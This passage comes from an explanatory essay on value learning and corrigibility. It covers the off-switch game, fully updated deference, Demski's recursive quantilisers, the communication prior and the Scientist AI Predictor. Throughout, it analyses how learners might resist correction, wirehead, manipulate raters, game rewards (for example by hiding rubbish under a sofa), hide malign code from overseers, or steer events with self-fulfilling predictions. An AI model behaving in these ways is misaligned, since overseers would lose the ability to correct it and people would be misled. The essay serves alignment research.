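Some ambiguity can remain. If every video makes hovering look like grasping, no rating depends on how people value hovering, so the learner can't find out how they value it. A second camera at the side would fix this. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs, taken over all the observations, cover every combination of features that can occur. Designers can sometimes meet this condition by showing raters more.

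In 2024, Lang and colleagues modelled a belief as a probability for every possible sequence of events, which is more than anyone could hold in mind or write down. Features are easier to handle, but nobody has a complete list of the ones people use. Lang and Forré therefore show that an approximate belief model is enough if it can represent every set of values and ratings that the true model allows, and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from the internal representations of large AI models, but the work is theoretical and they have not tested this.

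### A person who is still learning

Most methods for inferring preferences assume that the person already knows how to get what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who is still learning this, such as a viewer who tries several kinds of film before settling on thrillers. How much an observer can learn about the viewer's preferences depends on how the viewer's choices change over time.

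If the viewer's average loss per choice shrinks to zero, the observer can learn which option is best. The observer only needs to predict that the viewer likes whatever they chose last, and its total error is then at most one more than the viewer's total loss. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer can't in general learn from such a viewer how much better the best option is than the others. For example, if the viewer ends up watching only thrillers, the observer can't tell whether they like comedies almost as much.

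A viewer who follows the Boltzmann rule reveals more. Suppose they eventually choose thrillers 73 percent of the time and comedies 27 percent. The difference in reward is then ln(73/27)/β, or about 1/β, so the frequency of the persistent "mistakes" shows how close the options are. The observer can infer this difference only if they know β and the viewer's estimates approach the true rewards. If the viewer never corrects a wrong estimate of comedies, their choices will reflect that estimate instead.

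### Assistance games and fully updated deference

Assistance games, a broader name for the CIRL setting, use such a learner. The design is attractive partly because the robot's uncertainty about the shared goal gives it a reason to let people correct it. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues analysed this incentive in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017).

Suppose a robot thinks there is a 60 percent chance that its plan is worth 1 to the person and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −1. Going ahead is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits for the person's decision, and the person always allows a good plan and stops a bad one, waiting is worth 1 when the plan is good and 0 when it is bad, for an average of 0.6, so waiting is the robot's best option.

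If the robot believes that the person is right only nine times in ten, waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.5, which is still better than going ahead without asking. If q is the robot's probability that the plan is good, going ahead is worth 2q − 1 and waiting is worth q − 0.1. When q is above 0.9, the robot does better by going ahead, even if the person would have said no. In this example, the robot defers only while it considers the person more reliable than itself.

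A robot that defers to a person because it expects to learn from them has little reason to keep deferring once it has drawn every conclusion it can from the evidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called this the problem of fully updated deference. If the robot's likelihood model is wrong, it can reach this point while mistaken about what people want, and be too confident to accept the corrections it needs.

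The skimming rater shows how hard it can be to correct such a learner. After five comparisons, it gave odds of 59,049 to one that people want long answers. Suppose the designers now tell it that people want short ones. If it treats this as one more report with 90 percent accuracy, the odds fall only to 6,561 to one. The learner would need five corrections to return to even odds and a sixth to favour short answers. After fifty comparisons, it would need 51 corrections to favour them.

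Defenders of assistance games can correctly answer that nobody loses anything when a fully updated robot with a correct model stops deferring, because it knows what people want. But this answer makes safety depend on the likelihood model, and corrections are most valuable when that model is wrong.

A better reply is to include more possible rater errors in the model. If the designers had allowed a 1 percent chance that the rater always picks the longer answer, the odds after five comparisons would have been about 59 to one, and two corrections would have reversed them. After fifty comparisons, one correction would have been enough, because the learner would already have raised the probability that the rater has this fault. This works well for faults that the designers can list. They can't cover the rest by allowing for every possible planner, because the Armstrong–Mindermann result implies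 that such a learner would learn nothing from behaviour.

The learner could also watch for signs that its model is wrong. Milli and colleagues studied this in *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017) and suggested that robots should err on the side of obedience. If a learner assumes 90 percent accuracy, fifty favourable reports in a row would be a sign that its model is wrong. But a wrong model can also fit perfectly. The reversed explanation of the chess player predicts every move she makes, so no test of its predictions would expose it.

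Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* shows that a programming error in the reward functions a robot considers can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. Carey argues for systems that would still shut down as long as one small, verified component worked correctly, whatever errors the rest of the model contained, but acknowledges that simple ways of adding this guarantee to a value learner run into difficulties. Even a reliable off switch would only stop the learner. To correct it, people also need a way to change how it interprets the feedback it has already received.

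## Feedback that can be reinterpreted and learning at every level

Each learner described so far interprets its feedback by a fixed rule, such as a likelihood model, a list of possible rater errors or a limit on how many sources are corrupt. If the rule is wrong, the learner is hard to correct, because it interprets corrections by the same rule. Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, has proposed that no such rule should be permanent. His *Learning Normativity* (2020) describes a learner that treats all feedback as possibly wrong and can keep revising its view of what the feedback means.

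Demski uses "normativity" to mean correct behaviour, roughly what people mean by "should". He prefers the term to "values" because norms come out of negotiation between people and may not maximise any single set of values. People's behaviour is good evidence about norms, but a learner that only copied it would also copy their lapses. People can also give approval and state rules, and Demski treats both as evidence that could be mistaken.

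### Learning a language from people who make mistakes

Children learn English from people who stumble over words and break their own rules, yet they come to treat most of these lapses as mistakes rather than as part of the language. They have no definitive source for correct usage. Common usage includes common errors, native speakers sometimes misjudge sentences, and the rules people can state have exceptions that linguists are still working out. Still, nearly everyone learns to speak correctly, usually before being taught grammar.

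People also recognise correct usage better than they produce it, so they can often fix a sentence just after saying it. Demski thinks this gap could let a learner surpass its teachers. OpenAI had trained the GPT models of the time only to imitate text, so nothing in their training pushed them to write better than people. But readers would have recognised better writing by its perfect spelling or by arguments clearer than most people's.

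One reader of the proposal suspected that the difficulty came from languages changing, and that the rules of France's official language academy might work well if French stayed the same. Demski replied that even if English stopped changing today, people could not list all its rules and would make mistakes about the ones they did list.

The example shows that learning is possible without a gold standard, a measure that everyone agrees to treat as the truth. This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem, which applies only to learners without prior assumptions, because a child presumably brings expectations about what languages are like. Demski accepts that a Bayesian learner with the right prior would need no gold standard either, but the difficulty is getting that prior. He thinks learning it from people would go "99% of the way", but people don't fully endorse their own reactions.

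### Uncertain feedback and reinterpretable feedback

Demski's first requirement, **no perfect feedback**, is that the learner can cope if any one piece of data is corrupt. Two narrower requirements describe how it should cope.

**Uncertain feedback** lets people say how sure they are. In a Jeffrey update, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, they tell the learner what probability to end up with. With virtual evidence, they state only how strongly the feedback favours one answer, and the learner combines this with what it already believes. For example, someone who is fairly sure that users want short answers could give a probability of 80 percent in a Jeffrey update, or virtual evidence of 4 to 1.

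| Learner's probability beforehand | After a Jeffrey update to 80% | After virtual evidence of 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 50% |
| 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 95% | 80% | 98.7% |

The Jeffrey update makes the learner in the last row less confident, although the person meant to agree with it. Virtual evidence avoids this, since the person doesn't have to know the right final probability. Under either method, later evidence can still outweigh the feedback.

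**Reinterpretable feedback** goes further, because the learner can revise its interpretation of past feedback. It might find that a rater's judgments are worse just before lunch, that "weird" sometimes means "unusual" and sometimes "bad", or that people who say they don't understand a plan often mean that they don't endorse it. It should also keep the information in old labels when its concepts change. If people have sorted plants into fruit and vegetables, and the learner concludes that the distinction isn't useful, the labels may still be evidence of how people cook.

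The skimming rater shows how the two requirements differ. Suppose the learner discovers, after fifty comparisons, that the rater spent two seconds on each. If it can only treat feedback as uncertain, it can give the comparisons less weight. If it can reinterpret them, it can treat them as fairly accurate reports of which answer was longer and as no evidence about which answer people want.

A learner that assigns a 1 percent chance to a rater being biased can already reinterpret feedback to account for that one bias, and Lang and Forré's method can do the same for mistakes about what the rater saw. In both cases, the designers specify the possible interpretations in advance. Demski wants a learner that can acquire new ones.

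### The regress of specification

Training normally needs a loss function, a formula that scores the learner's errors so that training can reduce them. If the learner can revise what its feedback means, it is unclear what this formula should be. Under the requirement **no perfect loss function**, designers should not expect to write a loss function they would be happy to see fully optimised, for people's values or for anything else the learner has to learn.

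Demski arrives at this through a regress, in which each attempt to avoid specifying something leaves the designers with something else to specify.

| What the designers specify | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The values themselves | They leave something out, and optimisation finds the gap |
| A rule for learning values | A bad rule can lead to wireheading or manipulation, and behaviour alone can't separate values from errors |
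| A rule for learning that rule | It needs its own measure of success, which can also be wrong |

For the chess player who blunders when short of time, designers could simply write "she wants to win". If they want the learner to infer this from her moves instead, they have to tell it which moves are blunders. It could learn that from how people judge each other's mistakes, but then the designers have to tell it when those judgments are biased.

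Demski thinks each step adds something, since people can give useful though imperfect guidance about values, about learning values, and about learning how to learn them. He therefore asks for **learning at all levels**, with none of them fixed. The problem is that there are infinitely many levels and people can only comment on a few. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, which Demski wrote in 2021 to explain how his requirements fit together, adds that uncertainty at a high level would make learning below it almost impossible. For example, a learner can't learn from a thumbs-up, however many it receives, if it has no idea whether the gesture means approval or disapproval.

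His answer is **between-level sharing**, in which one learner handles all the levels, so a lesson from one level applies to the others. For example, a preference for simple explanations helps the learner choose both a theory of what people want and a theory of how to read ratings. If people object when the learner flatters a rater, it should also lower its confidence in any rule for reading ratings that makes flattery look successful.

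This doesn't end the regress completely, because somebody still has to write the program that shares lessons between levels. Demski grants that nobody can avoid all assumptions, but he objects that loss functions build in far more of them than their designers intend. The designers mean that "good things are roughly in this direction", but the formula defines exactly what is good, and optimisation exploits the difference.

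### Feedback on how the learner thinks

A teacher who takes marks off a correct answer because the working is faulty is giving **process-level feedback**. Demski argues that eliminating wireheading or manipulation requires it. When a reader asked whether this was proven, Demski said he had found no citation for it and explained his reasoning.

As with Cohen's box and camera, an agent can model its reward as coming from a button or as a sign of what people want, and the button model predicts the reward at least as well. More rewards can't correct an agent that adopts the button model, but a person who could inspect its reasoning could object to the model directly. The same is true of the theory that people want whatever their feedback indicates they want. This theory predicts the feedback very well, but it treats an answer the agent obtained by manipulation as being as valid as any other.

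Giving a Bayesian learner process-level feedback means telling it that a hypothesis is unacceptable. The simplest method is to delete the hypothesis and rescale the probabilities of the rest. Demski examines what this does in Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of Bayesian learning in which every computer program is a hypothesis and shorter programs start with higher probability. Programs that open with the same code tend to work in similar ways, so ideally deleting one would count against the others. In the following example, A1 and A2 share their opening code, and a person deletes A1.

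| Hypothesis | Before | After deleting A1 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 20% | 0% |
| A2 | 20% | 25% |
| B1 | 30% | 37.5% |
| B2 | 30% | 37.5% |

A2 has become more probable, even though it closely resembles a program that someone has just judged to be bad. The person would have to find and delete every bad hypothesis by hand. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* points out that Solomonoff induction's guarantees about how well it predicts its observations don't extend to feedback about the hypotheses themselves.

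Demski therefore wants the learner to generalise from process-level feedback, as it does from other data. One approach is to add an overseer, a second set of hypotheses about which of the original ones are harmful, and train it on examples that people have labelled. But the overseer's own hypotheses could be harmful too, and people could not give feedback on those. An overseer for the overseer would have the same problem. This is why Demski requires **whole-process feedback**, which lets people comment on every part of the system that adapts, including the part that handles their comments.

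It is not clear how to build this. The hypotheses would have to include evaluations of one another and of themselves, so the learner's confidence in a hypothesis could depend on its confidence in that same hypothesis. A new observation would make some hypotheses more probable, which would raise the probability of others they rate favorably and lower that of others they rate unfavorably. Demski says this seems to violate Bayes' rule. One reader proposed a system that logs its thoughts and has a component that reads the log and modifies the system, including the component itself. The reader guessed that a couple of people could solve the problem part-time in a few years. Demski did not claim it would take longer, but he thought separate solutions to his requirements might not work together.

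*Learning Normativity* lists further obstacles. People can't comment on reasoning they can't see, so they would need much better tools for inspecting what a system is doing. The learner has to start out fairly benign, because a malign one could reinterpret the feedback to suit itself. It also has to run its hypotheses to evaluate them, and a malign hypothesis could do damage when run, however improbable the learner considers it.

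### Recursive quantilisers

Demski sketched a design he calls recursive quantilisation to show that the requirements are not impossible to meet together. His form of quantiliser needs a value function V to rank the options, a distribution S that rarely produces a catastrophic option, and a number t that sets the top share of the ranked options it picks from. Designers usually supply all three, but in Demski's design other quantilisers supply them, and further quantilisers supply the inputs to those.

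So that the same kind of object can be used at every level, each quantiliser outputs a tuple

(o, V, S, t)

where o is the answer or plan that the user actually wants, and the other entries are inputs for other quantilisers. In practice the tuple would be a program or neural network able to produce these four things. The operation Q takes three tuples. It draws candidate tuples from the S of one, ranks them by the V of another, and picks at random from the top share given by the t of the last. The result is a new tuple.

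The inputs to Q can be outputs of earlier uses of Q, which gives a tree. One round needs three starting tuples, two rounds need nine, and five rounds need 243. The user reads o from the single tuple left at the end.

Demski replaces the infinite tree with a stationary distribution, D. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are independent draws from D, then Q(x₁, x₂, x₃) also has the distribution D, so another round would not change the distribution. A draw from D therefore comes from a system that has, in effect, already learned at every level.

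There are many stationary distributions, and some are useless or dangerous. For example, a group of tuples that rank themselves highest and propose only copies of themselves would reproduce indefinitely. The tree reaches a stationary distribution that depends on the distribution of the starting tuples, and the learner assigns probabilities to these starting distributions.

It can't simply assign probabilities to individual starting tuples, because a mixture of starting points doesn't lead to the corresponding mixture of results. Demski compares this to tossing a coin twice and checking whether the two tosses differ. They never differ if the coin always lands heads or always lands tails. A fair coin is the average of those two coins, but its tosses differ half the time.

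Feedback against a tuple lowers the probability of the starting distributions that produce it. Suppose two starting distributions are equally likely, and the first leads to a manipulative tuple 40 percent of the time and the second 5 percent. If the learner multiplies each distribution's probability by its chance of not producing that tuple, the odds shift from 1:1 to 0.60:0.95, and the probability of the first distribution falls from 50 to 39 percent. Everything else that the first distribution tends to produce also becomes less likely, whereas deleting a single hypothesis did not generalise in this way.

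People can give many kinds of feedback in this form. A complaint about an answer counts against every tuple containing that answer. Records of human behaviour count in favour of tuples whose S fits those records. People can also express views on how the system should judge safe distributions by giving feedback on how one tuple's V scores another tuple's S. Because the value functions have access to the code of other tuples, people can train them to give suspicious code a low score.

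This would take an enormous amount of computation, because the learner has to run a large tree many times to find out what each starting distribution leads to. Demski did not know of a better algorithm.

### The two failures Demski found

Demski scored the design against his own list of requirements and judged that it handled most of them well, but he found two serious failures.

The more important problem is that the feedback cannot be reinterpreted. Somebody has to decide how each piece of feedback translates into an update on tuples, and once the system makes that update, it is permanent. If the system later learns a much better way to interpret what people say, it can't apply it to feedback it has already used. The researcher John Wentworth suggested starting instead from the assumption that feedback is a message from someone. Demski agreed that this was "utterly missing" from his model,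 though he did not want to hard-code one model of communication.

The other failure can arise when most of the starting tuples are malign. They can select harmless-looking tuples with subtle bugs, which select others in turn. By the time the tree reaches its stationary distribution, the malign code is gone and only its effects remain, so people who look for it there will find nothing to object to. They could give feedback on the starting tuples directly, but no earlier tuple selected those, so the system can't generalise from that feedback to whatever would have selected similar ones.

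The only solution Demski saw was to assign probabilities directly to stationary distributions, which would make the starting tuples the same as the later ones. He called this "annoyingly non-constructive" because nobody knows how to find the stationary distributions without running the possibly malign code.

### Reading the feedback literally at first

Demski tried to repair both failures a few weeks later, in *Recursive Quantilizers II*. This version selects among question-answering systems. The user can ask such a system ordinary questions, and can also ask it for a safe distribution over question-answering systems or a value function for judging them.

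People supply the initial value function, which takes all feedback at face value. Suppose a user clicks "bad" under an answer and then types "sorry, wrong button". The initial function counts the click but not the comment. It scores the candidate systems, and a quantiliser picks from the better ones. These systems have learned from other examples to understand comments, so the value functions they propose treat the click as an accident. The next round uses those functions to reinterpret all the original feedback, and this repeats until another round changes nothing.

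Demski wanted the new design to meet two requirements that are in tension. **Arbitrary reinterpretation** means the system can entirely change its reading of the feedback. **Robust listening** means it can never reach a point where it ignores people. A system free to reinterpret anything could decide that "stop" means "carry on". The new design lets people who see bad behaviour add feedback against it, and the literal reading of that feedback rules out systems that behave that way before any cleverer reading begins. People can also add feedback against systems that fail to mark others down for such behaviour.

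This works only if the literal reading is good enough to start with. A few accidental clicks would do little harm. But if raters regularly marked down honest disagreement, the literal reading would favour systems that flatter people, and those systems would then propose the value functions for rereading the ratings. Demski hopes there is a "basin of attraction", a range of starting points from which each round improves on the last, but he doesn't show how wide that range is.

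A practical version would resemble iterated amplification, Paul Christiano's proposal for training increasingly capable systems in stages, with people using each system to help train the next. In Demski's version, quantilisation replaces the person's part in each stage, and a neural network then learns to imitate the result with less computation. People would have to add feedback along the way, because they can't foresee everything that will go wrong. Demski warns that a partly trained system could already assign near-certainty to people being mistaken about something important, and disregard their feedback. He suggests retraining from scratch with all the new feedback, at least early in training.

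He had also begun to doubt that quantilisers were the right starting point. A single quantiliser that picks from the top 1 percent makes a catastrophe at most 100 times as likely. But the design repeats this step, and if every round multiplied the risk by 100, a one-in-a-million risk would become a certainty after three rounds. One badly chosen value function could also spoil everything derived from it.

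A comment on the scheme suggests drawing each new system from close variants of the current one and requiring it to halve the chance of catastrophe. If the first round had a risk of r, the total would be r + r/2 + r/4 and so on, which never exceeds 2r. But each system's predecessors estimate its risk, so one bad estimate could undo the guarantee. "Close variant" is also hard to define, since a system could answer almost every question as before and differ only in preferring successors with the opposite values.

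### Rohin Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who reviewed both posts for the *Alignment Newsletter*, doubted that people could give good feedback at high levels, because when they think about how to learn to learn, they often miss considerations that would be obvious in a concrete case. Demski agreed that people would have to say something useful about several levels, but he wanted a system that could accept feedback at any level without needing it at every level. Advice on sound reasoning with probabilities, for example, applies to every level. If people struggle with high levels because they can't keep so many in mind at once, the system should try to infer what they would have said with a better memory.

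Shah also thought an imperfect way of interpreting feedback might be good enough. Treating feedback as uncertain often helps, and Shah suspected this explained the success of the Boltzmann rule. Demski answered that the rule works for current systems, but that it treats common mistakes as preferences, which would mislead a much more capable system. Shah agreed and said designers should replace the rule as systems improve.

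Shah and Demski disagreed about whether a method has to work at any level of capability. Shah considered it increasingly implausible that anyone would find such a method, and preferred to work in conditions where people notice a method failing and can fix it. For instance, a system could act freely only in situations on an approved list, revert to a safe policy everywhere else, and have its list extended over time. Demski replied that people may not know how capable their system is. GPT-3 could imitate many different people, so it had more knowledge than any one imitation revealed. Shah expected techniques to keep working after a large increase in computing power, which would leave time to develop the next ones.

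Perhaps Shah's most important objection was that a trained model may interpret feedback differently from the rule that trained it. Designers can use the crude Boltzmann rule to train a language model to follow instructions, and the model can learn what people mean by them and apply this understanding at every level, as people do. Demski said that learning from comparisons would still miss errors that people admit to, such as judging more harshly before lunch.

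Later evidence gives some support to both. Language models trained on simple comparisons have become good at working out what an instruction means. In the experiments with Anthropic's coding environments, what a model learned from rewarded cheating also depended on whether the researchers had told it that cheating was acceptable. But reward models still reproduce raters' shared preference for agreement, and the training rule gives the system no information that the raters would disown this preference if asked.

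Shah also pointed out to Demski that if the order of feedback matters, a few bad early pieces could lock the system into misreading all the rest, but if the order doesn't matter, the system can't get better at interpreting feedback over time. Demski replied that restarting avoids this dilemma, because each restart begins with a literal reading of everything people have said so far, and later rounds reread all of it with a better understanding. Shah still suspected that early feedback could lock in a bad reading, and they left the point unresolved. Restarting does seem to address the worry about order, though it takes a great deal of computation. It doesn't help when most of the feedback shares the same bias, since every restart begins with that bias.

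### Complete feedback

Demski returned to the problem in a short 2024 post on "complete feedback", part of his sequence *Pointing at Normativity*. Feedback is complete if the people training a system can use it to make any change they want, including changes to the hypotheses the system uses to explain its data. It is partial if they can comment only on some things and the system has to infer the rest. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses partial feedback, because the agent gets feedback on its actions only through rewards.

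He claims that there are always some bad hypotheses that no amount of partial feedback can rule out. For example, a tidying robot might be choosing between two hypotheses, "clean rooms are good" and "whatever gets rewarded is good". Both fit as long as the rater rewards clean rooms. If the rater then rewards the robot for a room where it has pushed the rubbish under the sofa, this counts against the first hypothesis but fits the second. If the rater later notices the trick and penalises it, the robot can conclude that hiding rubbish is no longer rewarded and still believe that reward is what matters.

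The same argument applies to systems trained only to predict. A system could learn to report what a person would conclude instead of what is true, and feedback from people who make the same mistakes would never distinguish the two. It could also contain a hypothesis that predicts accurately because it uses its predictions to influence events.

Demski describes complete feedback in terms of logical induction, a theory of reasoning in which programs called traders bet on statements, and the market prices serve as the system's probabilities. Traders that bet well gain money and therefore influence. People can give feedback by adding any trader they like. One trader can calculate all of another trader's bets and place the opposite ones, so people can oppose a particular hypothesis as well as a particular prediction.

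Demski calls this a weak form of corrigibility, which is a system's willingness to let people correct it, and considers it necessary but far from sufficient. People still have to recognise the bad hypotheses, and a bad hypothesis that already has enough influence might manipulate them into strengthening it. When a reader asked for the mathematics, Demski agreed the idea needed a better write-up and left open what such a system could provably learn.

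Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, objected that logical induction concerns beliefs, whereas corrigibility concerns desires. He thought it would be odd to call a system corrigible because people could make it believe that the sky is green. Demski replied that beliefs affect the world whenever somebody acts on them, so a system that only makes predictions has some responsibility for the effects of those predictions. A user could also turn a powerful predictor into something like an agent by asking it what the user will do now, given that the user soon owns a terrible weapon.

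Byrnes then warned that if training continually pushes a system towards accurate beliefs, people who insert inaccurate ones are working against the training, and the system may find a way around their changes. He made an exception for predictions that come true because the system makes them. For example, if the system will do whichever it predicts, stand up or stay seated, then either prediction would be accurate, and training for accuracy doesn't favour one over the other. Feedback that favours one therefore doesn't conflict with the training, and Byrnes regarded it as setting the system's preferences.

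He also questioned whether the bad hypotheses have to be there. Designers could restrict the system's world model to a limited class of models, too simple to contain hidden agents, and put the decision-making elsewhere. And an agent that judges plans by its present idea of what is good should have no incentive to seize its reward. These are reasonable answers to parts of the argument, but large neural networks are not a limited class in this sense, and judging plans by present standards does not correct mistakes in those standards.

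### Which future feedback to trust

A system with complete feedback accepts everything people have already told it. Feedback it expects to receive is harder to handle, because the system can influence it. Demski wants people to train the system to recognise legitimate feedback, which excludes anything obtained by manipulating people, and to avoid actions that would make future feedback illegitimate.

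Suppose an assistant expects that an article it considers misleading will lead its owner to tell it next month to stop giving financial advice. If it regards that future instruction as corrupt, it has a reason to change itself now so that it won't obey, which would be very bad if the article is right. But if it has to treat every instruction as valid, whatever prompted it, it gains by showing the owner articles that lead to the instructions it prefers, much as Armstrong's child chose a career by choosing which parent to ask.

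Demski raises the open technical question of whether a system can avoid both the incentive to ignore feedback it considers corrupt and the incentive to manipulate the people who give feedback. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that ignores future changes to its reward function. This agent has neither incentive, but only because it doesn't plan for what people will tell it later. Demski wants a system that does plan for this, so its safety depends on how well it has learned to tell a manipulated person from one who has simply changed their mind.

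## Reading feedback as somebody's statement

To distinguish a manipulated person from one who has changed their mind, a system has to work out why the person gave the feedback. This is easier if it treats each rating or instruction as something the person said. A statement is evidence about the speaker, and it is evidence about what is good only through what it reveals about the speaker. In the simplest version of this idea, which John Wentworth suggested to Demski, feedback is a message from someone.

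### The communication prior

Wentworth (2020) explains the suggestion with a word game in *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy*. Alice has a red triangle, a blue square or a red circle, and wants Bob to know which. She can send only one of three messages: "My object is round", "My object is red" or "This is not a pipe". Both players know the list.

Bob begins with the literal meaning. Write X for the object, M for the fact that a message states, and "M" for the words themselves. His first guess is an ordinary Bayesian update on the fact:

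P₀(X | "M") = P(M | X) · P(X) / P(M)

He then takes into account that Alice chose the message that would make her object as probable as possible under this first guess:

P₁(X | "M") ∝ P("M" maximises P₀(X | "M") | X) · P₀(X | "M")

| Message | Literal reading | Reading that allows for Alice's choice |
|---|---|---|
| "My object is round" | Circle | Circle |
| "My object is red" | Triangle or circle, ½ each | Triangle |
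| "This is not a pipe" | Any of the three, ⅓ each | Square |

If Alice had the circle, she would have called it round, because that message identifies it with certainty. "My object is red" must therefore mean the triangle. "This is not a pipe" is true of all three objects, but Alice had better messages for the circle and the triangle, so it must mean the square. Repeating the update changes nothing.

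Wentworth uses the term "communication prior" for the assumption that someone chose their words to be understood. In value learning, the message might be an instruction, from which the system infers what the person wants. Inverse reward design already treats a written reward function as such a message, and CIRL can treat a person's actions the same way. Wentworth's version assumes less, since it doesn't require people's values to take the form of a utility function.

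Bob's final reading should be consistent with how Alice chooses her messages, but Wentworth points out that many readings meet this condition. For instance, Bob could take both "round" and "red" to mean the circle, and "not a pipe" to mean the triangle or the square with equal probability. If Alice knew this, she would send "not a pipe" for the triangle, since "red" would mislead him. Bob's reading would be consistent with her choices, though he could never tell the triangle from the square. Which reading the players settle on depends on how each models the other.

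Real people don't choose their words as carefully as Alice does, so Wentworth would replace her with a rough model of a human speaker. If this speaker overlooks the word "round" one time in five and calls the circle red, then when Bob hears "red", he should give the circle a probability of 0.2/1.2, or 17 percent, whereas the idealised reading rules it out. A reply to the post cites research in which a literal model of people proved more robust than one that assumed they were trying to teach, presumably because the literal model ruled out less.

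The assumption also suits instructions better than clicks. The skimming rater picks the longer answer to get through the work, not to inform anyone. A learner that assumes the rater was trying to communicate will infer a meaning the rater didn't intend.

### The program as a message

Demski did not want to hard-code one model of communication, because the system could then never improve on it. He preferred to work out first how a system could learn at every level, and then teach it about communication along with wireheading and manipulation.

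A possible answer in Wentworth's proposal is to treat the system's own source code as a message too. Programmers write code because they expect it to produce what they want, so the code is evidence of their intentions even where it contains a mistake. A system that read its program this way might have concluded that the flipped reward sign in the 2019 work on human preferences was a mistake. It would need to be able to inspect and modify itself, and the rest of the program would have to work well enough for it to notice the error.

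Demski granted that this could meet his objection if the system could reinterpret its model of communication as well, but he thought that would be very difficult. Wentworth hopes for a "basin of convergence", much like Demski's basin of attraction, that covers errors in both the program and its model of people. He acknowledges that a system free to override everything has no fixed assumptions to fall back on if it starts outside the basin. He also says the idea solves "basically none of the core problems of alignment", since it still needs a good enough model of a person and some way to refer to human values.

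### Claims and facts in Scientist AI

A more developed proposal builds the distinction between a statement and its truth into the training data. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe the central component of Scientist AI, a design from the nonprofit LawZero. This component, the Predictor, estimates how probable a statement is, given a body of evidence. Its target is the Bayesian posterior

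P_n(·) = P₀(· | D_n)

where P₀ is a broad prior over explanations of the world and D_n is a fixed set of n records.

Each record is either a factual statement or a communication act. A factual statement gives a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone ran, or a proven result. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the average temperature in Zagreb in 2024 as an example. A communication act records that a named source said something, with the place and date. Material from most sources is recorded this way by default. For example, the claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward would be recorded only as a statement made on the Flat Earth Society's website in 2025.

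The truth of the claim is a separate variable that the Predictor has to infer. During training, a component called the Explainer proposes unobserved statements that might explain a record. Whenever a record is of someone claiming x, the Explainer must include "x is true" among these statements. The Predictor therefore has to estimate the probability of x even in subjects where the data contain few direct measurements.

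Suppose a rater called Ana praises a program that contains a bug. In ordinary reinforcement learning, her praise is the reward, so training makes similar programs more likely. Scientist AI's data would instead record that Ana called the program correct. Say that half of such programs are correct and that 80 percent of raters are careful. A careful rater praises every correct program and one faulty program in ten, while the other raters praise everything. The probability of praise is then 1 for a correct program and

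0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28

for a faulty one. Ana's praise raises the probability that the program is correct from 50 percent to 1/1.28, or 78 percent.

Someone then runs the program and it gives the wrong output. That result enters the data as a fact, and the probability that the program is correct falls to zero. Ana did praise the program, but her praise is now evidence about her. The probability that she praises everything is now 0.2/0.28, or 71 percent, up from 20 percent before she had rated anything. If she praises another program, the probability that it is correct rises only from 50 to 57 percent.

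If nobody had run the first program, the estimate would have stayed at 78 percent and depended on the assumed share of careful raters. Bengio and colleagues call the posterior "honest" because it has no motive to mislead, but they accept that it can be wrong if the prior is bad or the data are insufficient. The no-free-lunch theorem applies here as to any other learner.

The weakest part of the design is the labelling step, which sorts raw sources into claims and facts. Bengio and colleagues state what this step must achieve but give no algorithm for it. They expect occasional errors and recommend checking the data and withholding predictions when uncertainty is high. But direct measurements also arrive through a channel that can be faulty. If a thermometer is stuck at 30 degrees and the labelling step records the temperature as a fact, the Predictor will treat that as true. Designers could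 record only that the thermometer showed 30 degrees and leave the real temperature to be inferred, but someone still has to decide in advance which records to treat this way.

### No reward for consequences

If training rewarded a predictor for the effects of its answers, it could, like any other learner, learn to influence its feedback. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that no part of training favour a Predictor because of what happens, or what anyone expects to happen, when people use its answers. Developers cannot even choose between saved versions by their accuracy after release. They can add later events to the data for a future training run, but only as ordinary records.

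One of their examples shows that rewarding accuracy alone would not be enough. A number moves up or down by one at each step, and the Predictor publishes a forecast of the chance that it moves up. If the forecast is between ¼ and ¾, the actual chance is set equal to it, so any forecast in this range is correct once published. A Predictor that gave ¾ whenever the number was below 10 and ¼ whenever it was above would be perfectly accurate, and would also keep the number near 10.

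Bengio and colleagues rule this out with a symmetry condition on futures that the past and the prior treat alike. A Predictor that meets the condition and pulls the number towards 10 on one side must pull it equally hard towards −10 on the other, so it cannot hold the number at 10. It could still hold the number at 0, which is its own mirror image. They require the training process to be symmetric, but not every Predictor produced along the way, and they concede that this symmetry would be hard to verify from outside.

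Ordinary program code around the Predictor releases or withholds answers according to explicit rules that people can audit. It includes a guardrail, which uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would increase the chance of a specified harm and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

The safety theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the odds of the harm beyond a set limit despite the guardrail:

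P(dangerous) ≤ C · R

Before training, developers initialise a Predictor at random. If we group the possible random Predictors by how badly they score on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

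The proof only adds up the groups, so the result depends on C and R being small, and nobody can calculate either directly. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail protects users of a mental-health chatbot, and it would have to miss the danger 10,000 times for the chatbot to harm 100 users over 100 critical exchanges each. If 1 percent of Predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. They expect C to be small because no training signal points towards harmful Predictors.

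The theorem also measures danger by the posterior's estimates. If the data don't contain enough information to reveal a hazard, even a Predictor that matches the posterior perfectly will miss it. Bengio and colleagues exclude both deliberate misuse and honest mistakes like this from their guarantee.

### Honest answers and simulated evaluators

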